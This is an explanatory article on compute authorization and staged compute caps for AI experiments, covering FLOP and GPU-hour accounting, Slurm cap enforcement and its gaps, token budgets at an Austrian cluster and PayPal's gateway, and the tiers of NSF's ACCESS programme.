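# Compute authorization and staged compute caps for AI training and inference experiments

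## What is authorized, what is capped and how compute is counted

Compute authorization is permission to use a stated amount of computation, or compute, for a stated purpose. An organisation can require it before AI researchers start an experiment on its computers. It usually comes with a compute cap, which limits how much a person, a project or a single run may use. Some caps are staged, meaning that they start low and the organisation raises them in steps. In a stage review before each step, someone looks at stated evidence and decides whether to raise the cap, hold it or stop the work.

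University computing centres, public research funders, AI companies and legislators all use some form of compute authorization and caps, and some researchers have proposed treaties that would extend them to states. Caps are appealing because large AI experiments need scarce hardware that somebody controls, and a machine can check whether usage stays within a numerical limit. It is much less clear how far such a limit can replace people who read and judge research plans. That depends largely on what the permission covers, which quantity the cap limits and how it is counted.

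### A shared cluster and the work on it

A cluster is a group of computers connected by a fast network so that many can work on one problem. AI work relies mainly on the cluster's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. On a shared cluster, dozens or hundreds of researchers use the same machines. To run an experiment, a researcher writes a job, a short script that names the program, the number of GPUs and the time it needs. The researcher submits the job to the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run, when and on which machines. The cluster's owner typically grants each project an allocation, an amount of compute for a fixed period. Since jobs normally pass through the scheduler, the scheduler is the obvious place to check an approval or enforce a limit.

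Pre-training builds a language model from scratch. The model's parameters start as billions of random numbers, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running a model with its parameters fixed. It includes answering a chat question and most of what an AI agent does when it works through a long task on its own.

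RL training includes inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. A cap on training compute therefore needs a rule for whether generating those attempts counts toward it.

### Two senses of "signed"

People use "signed" authorization in two senses, and confusing them causes trouble. One is sign-off, a named person's recorded approval, such as a laboratory head approving a request on a web form or a safety committee chair confirming a decision by email. Sign-off is useful because someone with the authority to refuse has looked at the plan and taken responsibility for it. The record shows who approved the plan but not how carefully they read it.

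The other sense is cryptographic. A digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards, according to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the mechanism described by NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signatory holds two matching keys, a secret private one and a public one that anyone may have. Software usually condenses the message into a short digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed.

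On a cluster, the approving office could issue a signed token, a digital message that authorizes a given project to use 1,000 GPU-hours for pre-training until the end of March. The scheduler would verify the signature automatically before starting the job, so no one would need to be on hand.

That check does not show that anyone reviewed the request. Under the NIST standard, a signatory may be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so a script that signs every request it receives produces signatures as valid as a careful reviewer's. With a blind signature, the signer cannot even see the message. The scheme also depends on keeping the private key secret, since anyone who copies it can issue permissions. The scheduler must also independently verify whose public key it holds. Otherwise, NIST points out, anyone with a matching pair of keys could sign a message and attribute it to the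 President of the United States.

A valid token shows whose key issued the permission, but not that anyone judged the experiment. Showing that requires a reviewer's sign-off. A careful design would put the reviewer's name and a digest of the reviewed plan in the token, so that an auditor could later match the token to the sign-off. Even then, the scheduler can check amounts, dates and project names far more easily than it can check whether the job does what the plan described.

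### What a cap can limit, and why

An organisation may cap compute to share a scarce machine fairly, to control its costs, or to keep a risky experiment small until people know more about it. The purpose of a limit determines when it should change. A fair-sharing limit can sensibly loosen at night, when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, and a cost limit can rise as soon as someone pays for more compute. A safety limit should change only in response to evidence about the experiment, so a cluster with many fair-sharing and cost limits may still have none that serves safety.

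The amount of compute authorized matters as much as its purpose. Compute is mainly counted in GPU-hours and FLOPs. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, and a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication performed by a neural network.

| Quantity under the cap | What it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs held at once | Fair sharing | A modest job that runs for months can add up to a large training run |
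| Running time of one job | Fair sharing | A job can save its state, stop and resume as a new job; a short job can use many GPUs |
| Total GPU-hours | Cost control | A newer chip does more work in the same hour |
| Total FLOP | Comparing training runs across different chips | Someone has to estimate it, and better methods get more from the same total |
| Tokens | Use of finished models, including by agents | A token from a large model costs far more compute than one from a small model |

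Combining limits closes some of the gaps. A cap of 64 GPUs and a 30-day limit on running time together allow at most 46,080 GPU-hours, provided that the user cannot resubmit the job. A limit on total compute per job is therefore weak, and the limit has to apply to a project, or to a model and everything that went into it.

A cluster's accounts also leave out the compute used elsewhere to train existing models. If a researcher downloads a large model and trains it a little further, the accounts record only the further training, so the work looks like a small experiment.

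### Counting FLOP

For language models the standard estimates come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they are:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N for each token

The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which brings the factor to 6. For example, Chinchilla, a 2022 model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, puts its training compute at 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

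The short formulas leave out a term that grows with the context, the amount of text the model takes into account at once. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models used contexts of 1,024 tokens. For a model with Chinchilla's dimensions (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide), their fuller formula shows that the term adds about 1% to the compute per token at that length, but nearly doubles it at 100,000 tokens. Agents that work through long documents or histories can therefore use much more compute than a token count suggests.

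A rule must also say which operations count toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do this for a law with compute thresholds. They count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards: if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. They also count the compute behind any existing model that the developer builds on, which deals with the downloaded-model problem above. They exclude evaluations and compute that improves a model only through the lessons people draw from it. On a research cluster, that last exclusion could cover a good part of the year's work, even though the work still uses GPU-hours.

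The capability gained from a given number of FLOP also varies. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A FLOP cap set at Gopher's level would have allowed both models. Some policies try to account for such gains by using effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms.

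### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Clusters measure usage in GPU-hours, so a FLOP limit has to be converted. NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, a data-centre GPU, with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) in the number format common in training. The company's current specification sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for the same format, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which a regular share of the parameters are zero. The peak for ordinary training is half that, so anyone who converts a cap using the larger figure will be off by a factor of two.

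No large run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, gives a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 38% on 16,384. At 40%:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

At this rate, 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in European law, takes about 7 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 16,384 H100s would need about 18 days, and a university group with 80 H100s would need about ten years.

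The conversion is rough, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *MLSYSIM* cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips where utilisation was 57.8% counting all the operations the hardware performed, but 46.2% counting only those the model required. A meter on the chips would therefore have shown a quarter more FLOP than the formula.

Larger discrepancies are possible. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a news report, describes a Commission example in which a one-billion-parameter model took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model would have had to train on over 100 trillion tokens to reach that total by the 6 × N × D formula, which is implausible for its size. Perhaps the GPUs ran far below the assumed utilisation, or spent much of their time running a larger model whose outputs were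 used to train the small one. GPU-hours and FLOP measure different things, so a policy has to specify which one governs when they conflict.

### A staged cap, worked through

Suppose a new pre-training project on a cluster may use 1,000 GPU-hours, then 10,000 after one review and 100,000 after another, with each figure covering a single training run. We can estimate how large a model each stage allows from the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, which imply that a given budget is best used with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20 × N into the training formula gives FLOP = 120 × N², so N = √(FLOP / 120).

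| Cap (H100 GPU-hours) | Training FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.4 billion | 68 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 11 billion | 220 billion |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 34 billion | 680 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the cap allows a model about three times larger, because the extra compute is split between more parameters and more tokens. This is mildly reassuring for a reviewer, since an increase that looks alarming in GPU-hours is a smaller increase in model size. For the same reason, a cap has to be much lower to keep models even moderately smaller.

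The parameter column is a guide, not a limit. At one token per parameter, close to Gopher's ratio, the first stage could train a model of 15 billion parameters, though it would be a poor one for its size. Developers now more often do the opposite and train a small model on many tokens, because it is cheap to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Another of the Commission's examples in PPC Land has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That model is only slightly larger than the first-stage model in the table, but training it would take about 54,000 GPU-hours and therefore require the third stage.

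The project could also use the whole cap for inference. The 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of the first stage would produce about 205 billion tokens from a 3.4-billion-parameter model, three times as many as it takes to train one. With a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model, the same compute would produce about 10 billion tokens, enough for 200,000 agent tasks of 50,000 tokens each. The real numbers would be lower, possibly several times lower, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and long contexts require additional compute. An authorization that states only the amount of compute permits both training and inference, but a reviewer who approved 1,000 GPU-hours with a small training run in mind might feel quite differently about tens of thousands of agent tasks on a far more capable model.

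## How a university cluster enforces approvals and limits

Many research clusters run on Slurm, an open-source scheduler from the company SchedMD. Its developers designed it to share machines among competing users, and most of its limits serve that purpose, but an administrator can also use them to hold a project to a fixed amount of compute. With the default settings, though, a cap that appears to limit a project's total compute is much looser than that.

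### One job from submission to start

Suppose a doctoral student wants to fine-tune a language model on eight GPUs for three days. Her job script names the program, the eight GPUs and a time limit of 72 hours, and she submits it with a command. SchedMD's *Overview* describes a central program, the controller, that manages the queue, and a smaller program on each machine that waits for work, runs it and reports back. The student's command sends her request and user identity to the controller.

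SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* gives the order in which the controller handles the request. The controller first runs any submission plugins the site has installed, which are scripts that can change or reject a request. It then checks that the options are valid for this user and within the limits. If no other runnable job has a higher priority, it looks for free machines immediately. Otherwise it confirms that the job could run on an empty cluster and puts the job in the queue. Either way, the student gets a job number or an error almost at once.

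The validity check relies on a database record called an association, which links a user to an account on a particular cluster. It can also link them to a partition, a set of machines with its own rules. The account usually stands for a research group or project. An association is the closest thing in Slurm to a standing permission. An administrator creates it after the project receives its allocation.

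Each job also has a quality-of-service class, which affects its priority and sets further limits. GLiCID's *QOS* lists the classes on this French research cluster. The "normal" class allows five minutes on one GPU. The "short" class allows one day and "medium" allows three, both with at most two GPUs per user. In any of these classes, Slurm would reject the student's request for eight GPUs at submission, because GLiCID has enabled an option to reject any job that exceeds a limit by itself. Without that option, the job would wait in the queue, according to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*.

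An administrator can set limits in several places. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* lists an order of precedence that begins with the partition's class, followed by the job's class, the user's association, and then the accounts above it. For most limits, Slurm uses the first value it finds, so a limit on a user may have no effect if a class also sets one. For example, if the partition's class allows 20 running jobs and the user's association allows four, the user can run 20. Group totals are partly an exception, since a tight limit on an account holds even when one of its users has a looser one.

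Association limits have no effect until the administrator turns on enforcement, which is off by default. Until then, jobs can exceed a cap even though it is recorded and visible in the database.

### The signed job credential

Once the controller has chosen machines for the student's job, her script starts the training program with a command called srun. Srun requests permission from the controller to use the machines, and the controller returns a digitally signed credential that identifies the resources. Srun passes the credential to the first machine, which validates the signature and forwards the request to the others. Each machine also checks that nobody has since cancelled the job. SchedMD explains that leaving the controller out of this last exchange reduces its workload. The signature lets a machine verify instructions from a user's command without contacting the controller.

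SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, gives the credential a default lifetime of 120 seconds. The credential only has to be valid for the launch, and the job can then run for days. The controller issues it automatically to show that Slurm assigned these machines to this job. It doesn't record anyone's judgement about the experiment.

It is also weaker than a digital signature in NIST's sense, where only the signatory holds the private key. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two ways to create and check credentials, and both require every host in the cluster to hold the same secret key, so any host that can check a credential also has the key needed to make one. Someone who gained full control of one compute node could presumably forge permissions that the other nodes would accept. That may be tolerable on a cluster where the aim is to keep users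 off each other's machines. An organisation that wanted proof of a safety approval would need a separate key, held by the approving office and not stored on the compute nodes.

### A cap on a group's GPU-minutes

Slurm's nearest equivalent to a compute cap is a setting called GrpTRESMins, which limits the total minutes of a resource that an account's past and present jobs may use. TRES stands for "trackable resources", such as processors, memory and GPUs. An administrator would enter a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours, or 600,000 GPU-minutes, as `GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=600000`.

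Suppose, ignoring decay for now, that the student's group has used 9,400 GPU-hours of this cap, leaving 600. Her job needs 8 × 72 = 576 GPU-hours, so it starts. A colleague then submits a job that needs one GPU for 48 hours, or 48 GPU-hours. Only 24 GPU-hours remain after the student's job, so the two jobs cannot both finish under the cap.

With the "safe" enforcement option on, Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the cap, so the colleague's job waits. The check uses the time limit in the job script because the actual run time isn't known in advance. Users therefore have a reason to estimate their time carefully, since an overly long estimate can keep a job from starting.

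With "safe" off, Slurm starts jobs as long as the group has not yet reached its cap. The colleague's job therefore starts straight away too, and over its 48 hours the two jobs use 9 × 48 = 432 GPU-hours. The remaining 168 last the student's eight GPUs another 21 hours. After 69 hours the group reaches the cap, and Slurm kills every GPU job still running in the account, which keeps the group's usage almost exactly at the cap. The student's run ends about three hours before it would have finished. It has used 552 GPU-hours, and she has no result unless her program saved its state along the way.

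According to SchedMD, when "safe" is on, Slurm will not kill a job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit after the job has started. This protects work in progress, but also work that a reviewer might want to stop. If someone finds a problem halfway through a training run and cuts the project's cap to zero, new jobs cannot start, but the training run continues. To stop it, the administrator has to cancel that job individually or delete the association, which immediately cancels all of its jobs, including harmless ones.

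Jobs can use more compute than the caps record or allow. Each quality-of-service class has a usage factor that multiplies the recorded use of its jobs. At a factor of 0.5, Slurm counts half the time toward the cap, and at 0 it counts none, so a group with access to such a class could run jobs in it indefinitely without approaching its cap. Slurm can also fail to enforce limits on specific GPU models. If an administrator allows each user one GPU of a particular model and a user requests two GPUs without naming a model, Slurm does not apply the limit, and the user may get two of the restricted model. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and supplies a short submission plugin that forces users to name the model.

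### How decay turns a total into a rate

The most consequential setting makes Slurm reduce each group's recorded use over time, though an administrator might never think of it as part of the cap. The reduction is mainly meant to help share the machine fairly. Groups that have recently used more than their share move further back in the queue, but a busy month does not count against them forever. Fair-sharing alone never blocks a group from running jobs. GrpTRESMins does, but it uses the same decaying record.

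SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula:

recorded use = current period + D × last period + D² × the period before + …

D is slightly below one, and the administrator sets it indirectly by choosing a half-life, the time in which a group's recorded use falls by half if the group runs nothing. The default half-life is seven days, and Slurm recalculates every five minutes, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*. With a half-life of one day, an idle user's recorded use falls by 96.9% in five days, according to a support reply by SchedMD staff, *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025).

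With the default decay switched on in the example, the group's recorded use at 9,400 GPU-hours falls by about 39 GPU-hours per hour. The colleague's job needed 24 GPU-hours more than the cap had left, so it starts after roughly 40 minutes, without anyone reviewing anything or raising the cap. If the whole group ran no jobs for a week instead, its recorded use would fall to 4,700 GPU-hours, leaving more than half of its cap free.

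A group that never stops can keep going at whatever rate the record decays. Recorded use settles where new use balances the decay:

sustained rate = cap × 0.693 / half-life

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It also appears in the line of Slurm's code that sets D, which a staff member quoted in SchedMD's *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?* (2021). For a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours and a half-life of seven days, the rate is about 990 GPU-hours a day, or 41 GPUs running continuously.

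Half-lives vary widely between universities. On Slurm's user mailing list, Djohari (2020), in *Multifactor priority configuration*, reported a half-life of one day at Case Western Reserve University, while Bennett (2020), in *Multifactor priority configuration*, said that the Free University of Berlin kept the default. On another list, Harvill (2022), in *Question about fair share*, said that the University of Nebraska used 30 days. All three were discussing job priority, and none mentioned a cap. The table shows what a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours would amount to under each of these settings and under two settings without decay.

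| Setting | GPUs in constant use | GPU-hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 1 day | 289 | 2.5 million |
| Half-life of 7 days (default) | 41 | 361,000 |
| Half-life of 30 days | 10 | 84,000 |
| No decay, monthly reset | 14 | 120,000 |
| No decay, no reset | none after the first 10,000 GPU-hours | 10,000 |

The first three rows leave out the initial 10,000 GPU-hours that a group can use before decay matters. With "safe" on, the rates would be somewhat lower, because a job can't start until there is enough room under the limit for the whole job.

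This is a serious problem for a staged cap. Suppose a project may use 10,000 GPU-hours until a review raises its limit to 100,000. Under the default half-life, it could pass 100,000 in about three months without a review if its training run saves its state and resumes as a series of jobs. The cap would still stop the project from using 100,000 GPU-hours in a week. But it would work only as a rate limit, which helps users share a machine and does little to keep a model below a certain size.

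An administrator can turn decay off for the whole cluster by setting the half-life to zero, but this also changes everyone's priorities. Slurm then requires a regular usage reset, at intervals from a day to a year, so the cap becomes an allowance per period. SchedMD generally advises against relying on resets, because the cluster has nothing to run once every group has used up its time. That idle time is wasteful when the goal is to share a machine, but it may be the intended result of a safety limit.

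The better tool is Slurm's NoDecay flag, which is set on a quality-of-service class. SchedMD describes the result as a quota that Slurm does not replenish automatically. Once jobs in the class have used it up, later jobs wait until an administrator raises the limit or resets the usage count to zero. A site could create one such class for each pre-training project, start it at 1,000 GPU-hours and raise the limit by hand after each stage review. Slurm would then enforce a staged cap, provided that the project could not submit its training jobs under another class, but it would not record why the administrator raised the limit.

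### Approval records at DHinfra.at

DHinfra.at is a small Austrian cluster for digital humanities researchers, who work on material such as old newspapers, job advertisements and archival registers. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 GPUs in Graz and Krems and a team of about one and a half full-time posts. Slurm runs the jobs. The team worked mostly on the console, a web service layered above Slurm where users request access and check their quotas.

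The console cannot change the cluster directly. When someone asks to add a member, create a project, get remote access or enlarge a storage quota, the console stores the request in a database. A separate program, pm-agent, regularly polls the console for approved requests and carries them out. Only pm-agent holds the cluster credentials, so an intruder who breaks into the public website won't find them there. The database also records an approver and a reason for every privileged action.

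An auditor could use this sign-off record a year later to find out who let a project onto the cluster and on what grounds, without relying on anyone's memory or email. The record covers people, projects and resources, but not individual experiments. Once a project has access, its members submit jobs to Slurm without further approval. The paper also doesn't describe any signature on the rows, so an intruder with full control of the console could perhaps mark a request as approved and wait for pm-agent to act on it. If approvers signed requests with their own keys, pm-agent could check that a real approver had agreed.

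### Group budgets and cost factors

Many DHinfra.at users never run a job at all. They send text to a language model on the cluster and get text back, and the console limits this with budgets counted in tokens. Each budget belongs to a group, with one window that starts at midnight and another that covers the calendar week:

cap = number of members × default per user per window

The console fixes a group's cap when a window opens. With a default of one million tokens per member per day (an invented figure, since the paper gives none), a group of five has five million. If a sixth person joins at noon, the cap stays at five million until midnight. Groups can still get more compute by adding members, so whoever approves a new member also approves a larger budget, perhaps without realizing it. Staff can override a group's cap with a fixed number or a multiplier, and the system logs who did so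 and why. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues treat these overrides as routine.

Because a token costs more on a large model than on a small one, each model has a cost factor for input and another for output. The console multiplies the raw tokens by these factors before deducting them from the budget. Suppose a large model has factors of 2 for input and 4 for output, and a small one has 0.5 for both. A request with 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens then uses 88,000 tokens of the budget on the large model and 21,000 on the small one. The group's budget of five million tokens would cover 56 such requests to the large model or 238 to the small one.

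The factors make the budget a better measure of compute, but its accuracy depends on the values that staff choose. To approximate a FLOP cap, staff would have to set each factor in proportion to the model's parameter count, so that a token would use almost nine times as much of the budget on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion-parameter one. Lowering a model's factor to encourage its use would make the budget a less accurate measure of compute.

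The cluster runs all its shared models under a single service account, so Slurm attributes their GPU time to that account and not to the groups that send the requests. A group's GPU-hours and tokens are therefore recorded separately, and a cap on only one leaves the other unlimited.

### How far a group can overrun

The console checks a group's budget before it accepts a request and records the use when the request finishes. If a group crosses its cap in the middle of a response, the console rejects the next request and lets the ones already streaming run to completion. The overrun therefore depends on how many requests can be in progress at once. For a single model it stays below:

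k × (input factor × I + output factor × O)

where k is the number of simultaneous requests that the console allows for the model, and I and O are the largest input and output of a request. The worst case comes when a group with almost nothing left fills every slot just before the first response finishes.

Suppose both factors are 1 and a model handles 32 requests at once, each with up to 100,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The overrun could approach 32 × 108,000 ≈ 3.5 million tokens, or 69% of the five-million cap. For a model that handles one request at a time, it could be at most 108,000 tokens, or about 2%. A group using several models at once could overrun on each, and the overruns would add up. An overrun late on Monday does not reduce Tuesday's cap, but it counts toward the weekly budget, so a group that overruns every night will run out sooner in the week.

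The team could close this gap by reserving the most compute a request could use before accepting it, much as Slurm's "safe" option does for jobs. The system would then refuse some requests that would have fitted within the cap. Letting responses finish seems sensible for a humanities cluster, where an overrun just makes somebody else wait a little longer. A cap meant to stop a hazardous experiment would need the stricter rule.

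Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues present a working design but little evidence about its effects. They tested model swapping at a workshop with many simultaneous users. Their automated tests check the approval queue and budget enforcement using simulated storage and scheduling. They report that early users wasted some of the hardware, and that staff noticed this through monitoring and contacted them. They give no figures for utilisation, refused requests or budget overruns. They had planned the public launch for the second half of 2026, so the controls had not yet been tested on the full range of users.

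### Layered caps in a company gateway

PayPal has built similar controls for a far larger group of users. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications use to reach over 100 language models. It handles about 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway runs on Envoy, an open-source proxy that receives and forwards network requests. Most of the gateway's controls act before a request leaves the company. It governs the use of models and does not schedule training jobs.

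PayPal's caps are in dollars and apply to each person over a day, a week or a month. For each cap the gateway adds up what the person has spent in the window on the models it covers, and divides by the limit:

utilisation = spending on the covered models in the window / limit

When utilisation reaches 1, the gateway can block further requests to those models. A user who has spent the budget for the most expensive models can still use cheaper ones. Dollar caps are convenient for a finance department, but the amount of compute they allow changes with prices. If a supplier halves its price, the same cap buys twice as many tokens.

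The software also requires the monthly cap to exceed the weekly cap, and the weekly cap to exceed the daily cap. This prevents mistakes such as combining a weekly cap of $40 with a daily cap of $50, where the daily cap could never take effect. Some caps can still be redundant. Limits of $50 a day, $360 a week and $2,000 a month pass the check, but someone who spends the full $50 every day reaches only $350 in a week and $1,550 in a 31-day month, so the weekly and monthly caps would never take effect.

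Central administrators set caps for the whole company, and each business unit's administrators can set caps for their own people. A unit's cap can replace the central one, even if it is higher, unless the central administrators have locked the central cap. A lock can set a maximum or fix an exact value. If the central cap is $600 a month with a locked maximum of $1,000, a unit can set a cap of $900, but the gateway will reject $1,200. If the central administrators later reduce the maximum to $800, the gateway also cuts the unit's cap to $800. DHinfra.at has a single level of authority, and Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues list among their open questions how to handle several institutions that each want to set their own quotas.

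Changes to a unit's caps wait in a queue and take effect only when a central administrator approves them, unless central administrators have allowed automatic approval. Nobody may approve their own request, and a rejection must include a comment. The system can also tie an approval to the exact change the reviewer saw, so that it detects any edit made between review and activation. Otherwise someone could get approval for a small increase and then enlarge it.

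PayPal also comes closer than Slurm to the signed token used in a compute authorization. Certain internal platforms can obtain a signed, time-limited token that identifies the user and the platform. The token may also include a spending limit for a whole workflow, which matters most for AI agents. This limit applies in addition to the user's own, and work stops when either is reached.

New caps start in "shadow mode", where the gateway calculates who would have hit the limit but blocks nobody. Because the gateway keeps separate totals for each model, a cap added on the 20th of the month counts spending from the 1st and could block people as soon as it takes effect. Shadow mode lets administrators find this out in advance. They would be wise to check that someone later switches the cap to real enforcement.

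Sasidharan and colleagues tested the gateway against a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds. At up to about 2,260 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. No request failed. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could identify them from memory, which is faster than checking thousands of different people. The test also left out the processing of responses and did not increase the load until the system failed. PayPal reports 99.999% availability in production.

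These results counter the common objection that central controls slow everyone down, but they provide little evidence on whether the caps work. The paper doesn't report how many requests were blocked or increases refused, and it doesn't compare spending with and without the caps. The gateway records spending only when a response ends, so users could exceed their caps in the same way as at DHinfra.at, but the paper doesn't measure these overruns. The personal caps also exclude requests from business applications, which PayPal handles through a separate registration. Those requests could account for a large share of the compute at a company that uses AI heavily in its applications.

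### Purpose and risk

When the student's job reaches Slurm, the controller receives her name, her account, a class and a request for eight GPUs for 72 hours. This information would be the same whether she was training a model to transcribe parish registers or to find security holes in hospital software. Either job would use 576 GPU-hours, and Slurm would sign the same kind of credential for it.

Slurm supports labels called workload characterization keys, and it can refuse a job if the user has no right to the label on it. An administrator could create a label for approved pre-training and give it only to people whose plans have passed a review. Slurm would check that the user may use the label, but not that the program matches it. The site can also store every job script in the accounting database for later reading, as SchedMD documents, but the script will often contain little more than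 a command to run `train.py`, with the data and the training method in other files.

PayPal's gateway has the text of each request, and for some uses it scans that text for personal and payment data, using fixed rules and a trained model. Sasidharan and colleagues say that this detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure without eliminating it. Card numbers and dates of birth are comparatively easy to detect because they have recognisable forms. Dangerous research is harder to detect because it has no fixed format, and any single request in it may look like ordinary programming. To judge it, somebody has to know what the researcher is trying to find out, and the usual place to ask is the application for compute, before any jobs reach the scheduler.

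## How public research computing is granted in stages

Public computing programmes ask applicants what they want to study and how much compute they need, and require more justification for larger requests. ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has four project tiers and releases most of its compute in two halves, with a written report in between. This structure is close to a staged cap, but the reviewers judge whether a researcher will use a scarce machine well, and a project can satisfy them without anyone asking what harm a trained model could do.

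### The four ACCESS tiers

Most ACCESS projects receive credits, which researchers exchange for time or storage on a particular machine. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, a credit is worth about one hour on a processor core or one gigabyte of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more than one credit. The table combines the limits in ACCESS's *Project Types* with the instructions in its *Prepare Requests*.

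| Tier | Credit limit | What the applicant submits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Summary of the planned work, CV | Check of eligibility and of whether the resources are suitable |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | Summary, CV, one-page description | Same check |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Summary, CV, three-page description with an estimate of the compute needed | Merit review by committee members |
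| Maximize | None; ACCESS grants each machine's own units | Main document of up to ten pages, performance data, CVs | Merit review by the full committee, twice a year |

Credits convert to computing time at different rates on different machines, so the limits do not correspond to a fixed number of GPU-hours. In a course example from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), an hour on half of an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU before the H100, uses 32 units. If one credit equals one unit, an hour on a full A100 uses 64 credits, and the three limits come to roughly 6,000, 23,000 and 47,000 GPU-hours.

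At that rate, the first half of an Explore project's credits would convert to about 3,100 A100-hours. An H100 is roughly twice as fast, so by the formulas given earlier, this is enough to train a model of about 4 billion parameters from scratch. The applicant would have submitted a summary and a CV. The organisation that runs the machine, which ACCESS calls a resource provider, must still approve the exchange of credits, and it considers whether the work suits the machine and whether the machine has capacity available.

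### Moving up a tier

To get the second half of the credits, the principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for it, files a progress report of up to three pages. The report covers what the team has done, how the resources helped, which publications are in progress and how the team will finish the project. ACCESS typically decides within two weeks.

A team that uses up its tier's credits can apply for a larger tier and describe its progress in the new proposal. ACCESS then starts the project with half of the new tier's total "minus the amount consumed" in the old one. The wording is ambiguous about whether ACCESS halves or subtracts first. Halving first would leave a project that had used all 1.5 million Discover credits with nothing at the start of Accelerate, so ACCESS presumably subtracts first, which gives the project 750,000.

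The credits for any one grant cannot exceed the Accelerate limit, but a researcher with four grants can have four projects, each with its own limit. Credits cannot move between projects, but a saved model is a file and can be copied from one to another. All four projects could therefore contribute to one large model, and the accounts would still show four medium-sized projects. That might breach the programme's terms, which restrict each project to its stated goals, but enforcement would depend on someone noticing the breach.

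Larger projects go to Maximize, which has no fixed upper limit. In the main document, applicants set out their research questions and calculate the compute for each experiment. In another document, they report how fast their code runs and how well it scales to more processors. Reviewers can reject a proposal that omits these measurements or does not describe the other computers available to the team. The next window opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027, and awards begin on 1 April.

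Volunteers from universities, laboratories and companies serve on the review committee for about three years. They may not review requests from their own institution, former students or recent collaborators. They judge each request without considering how much machine time is available. If they recommend far more time than is available, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants.

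A Maximize award usually lasts 12 months. To renew it, the investigator sends the committee a progress report that explains any departure from the plan and any large unused balance. In the smaller tiers, a project can run as long as the grant that supports it, then renew under a new grant with a full set of credits. A project without a grant can be extended one year at a time, for up to five years in total, if it stays within its original limit.

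### What counts as progress

ACCESS reviewers consider whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned experiments are necessary and sufficient, and whether the team will use the machine efficiently. They also check that the request matches any grant supporting the work. If a funder has already reviewed the science, ACCESS doesn't review it again. None of its criteria concerns harm the results might cause.

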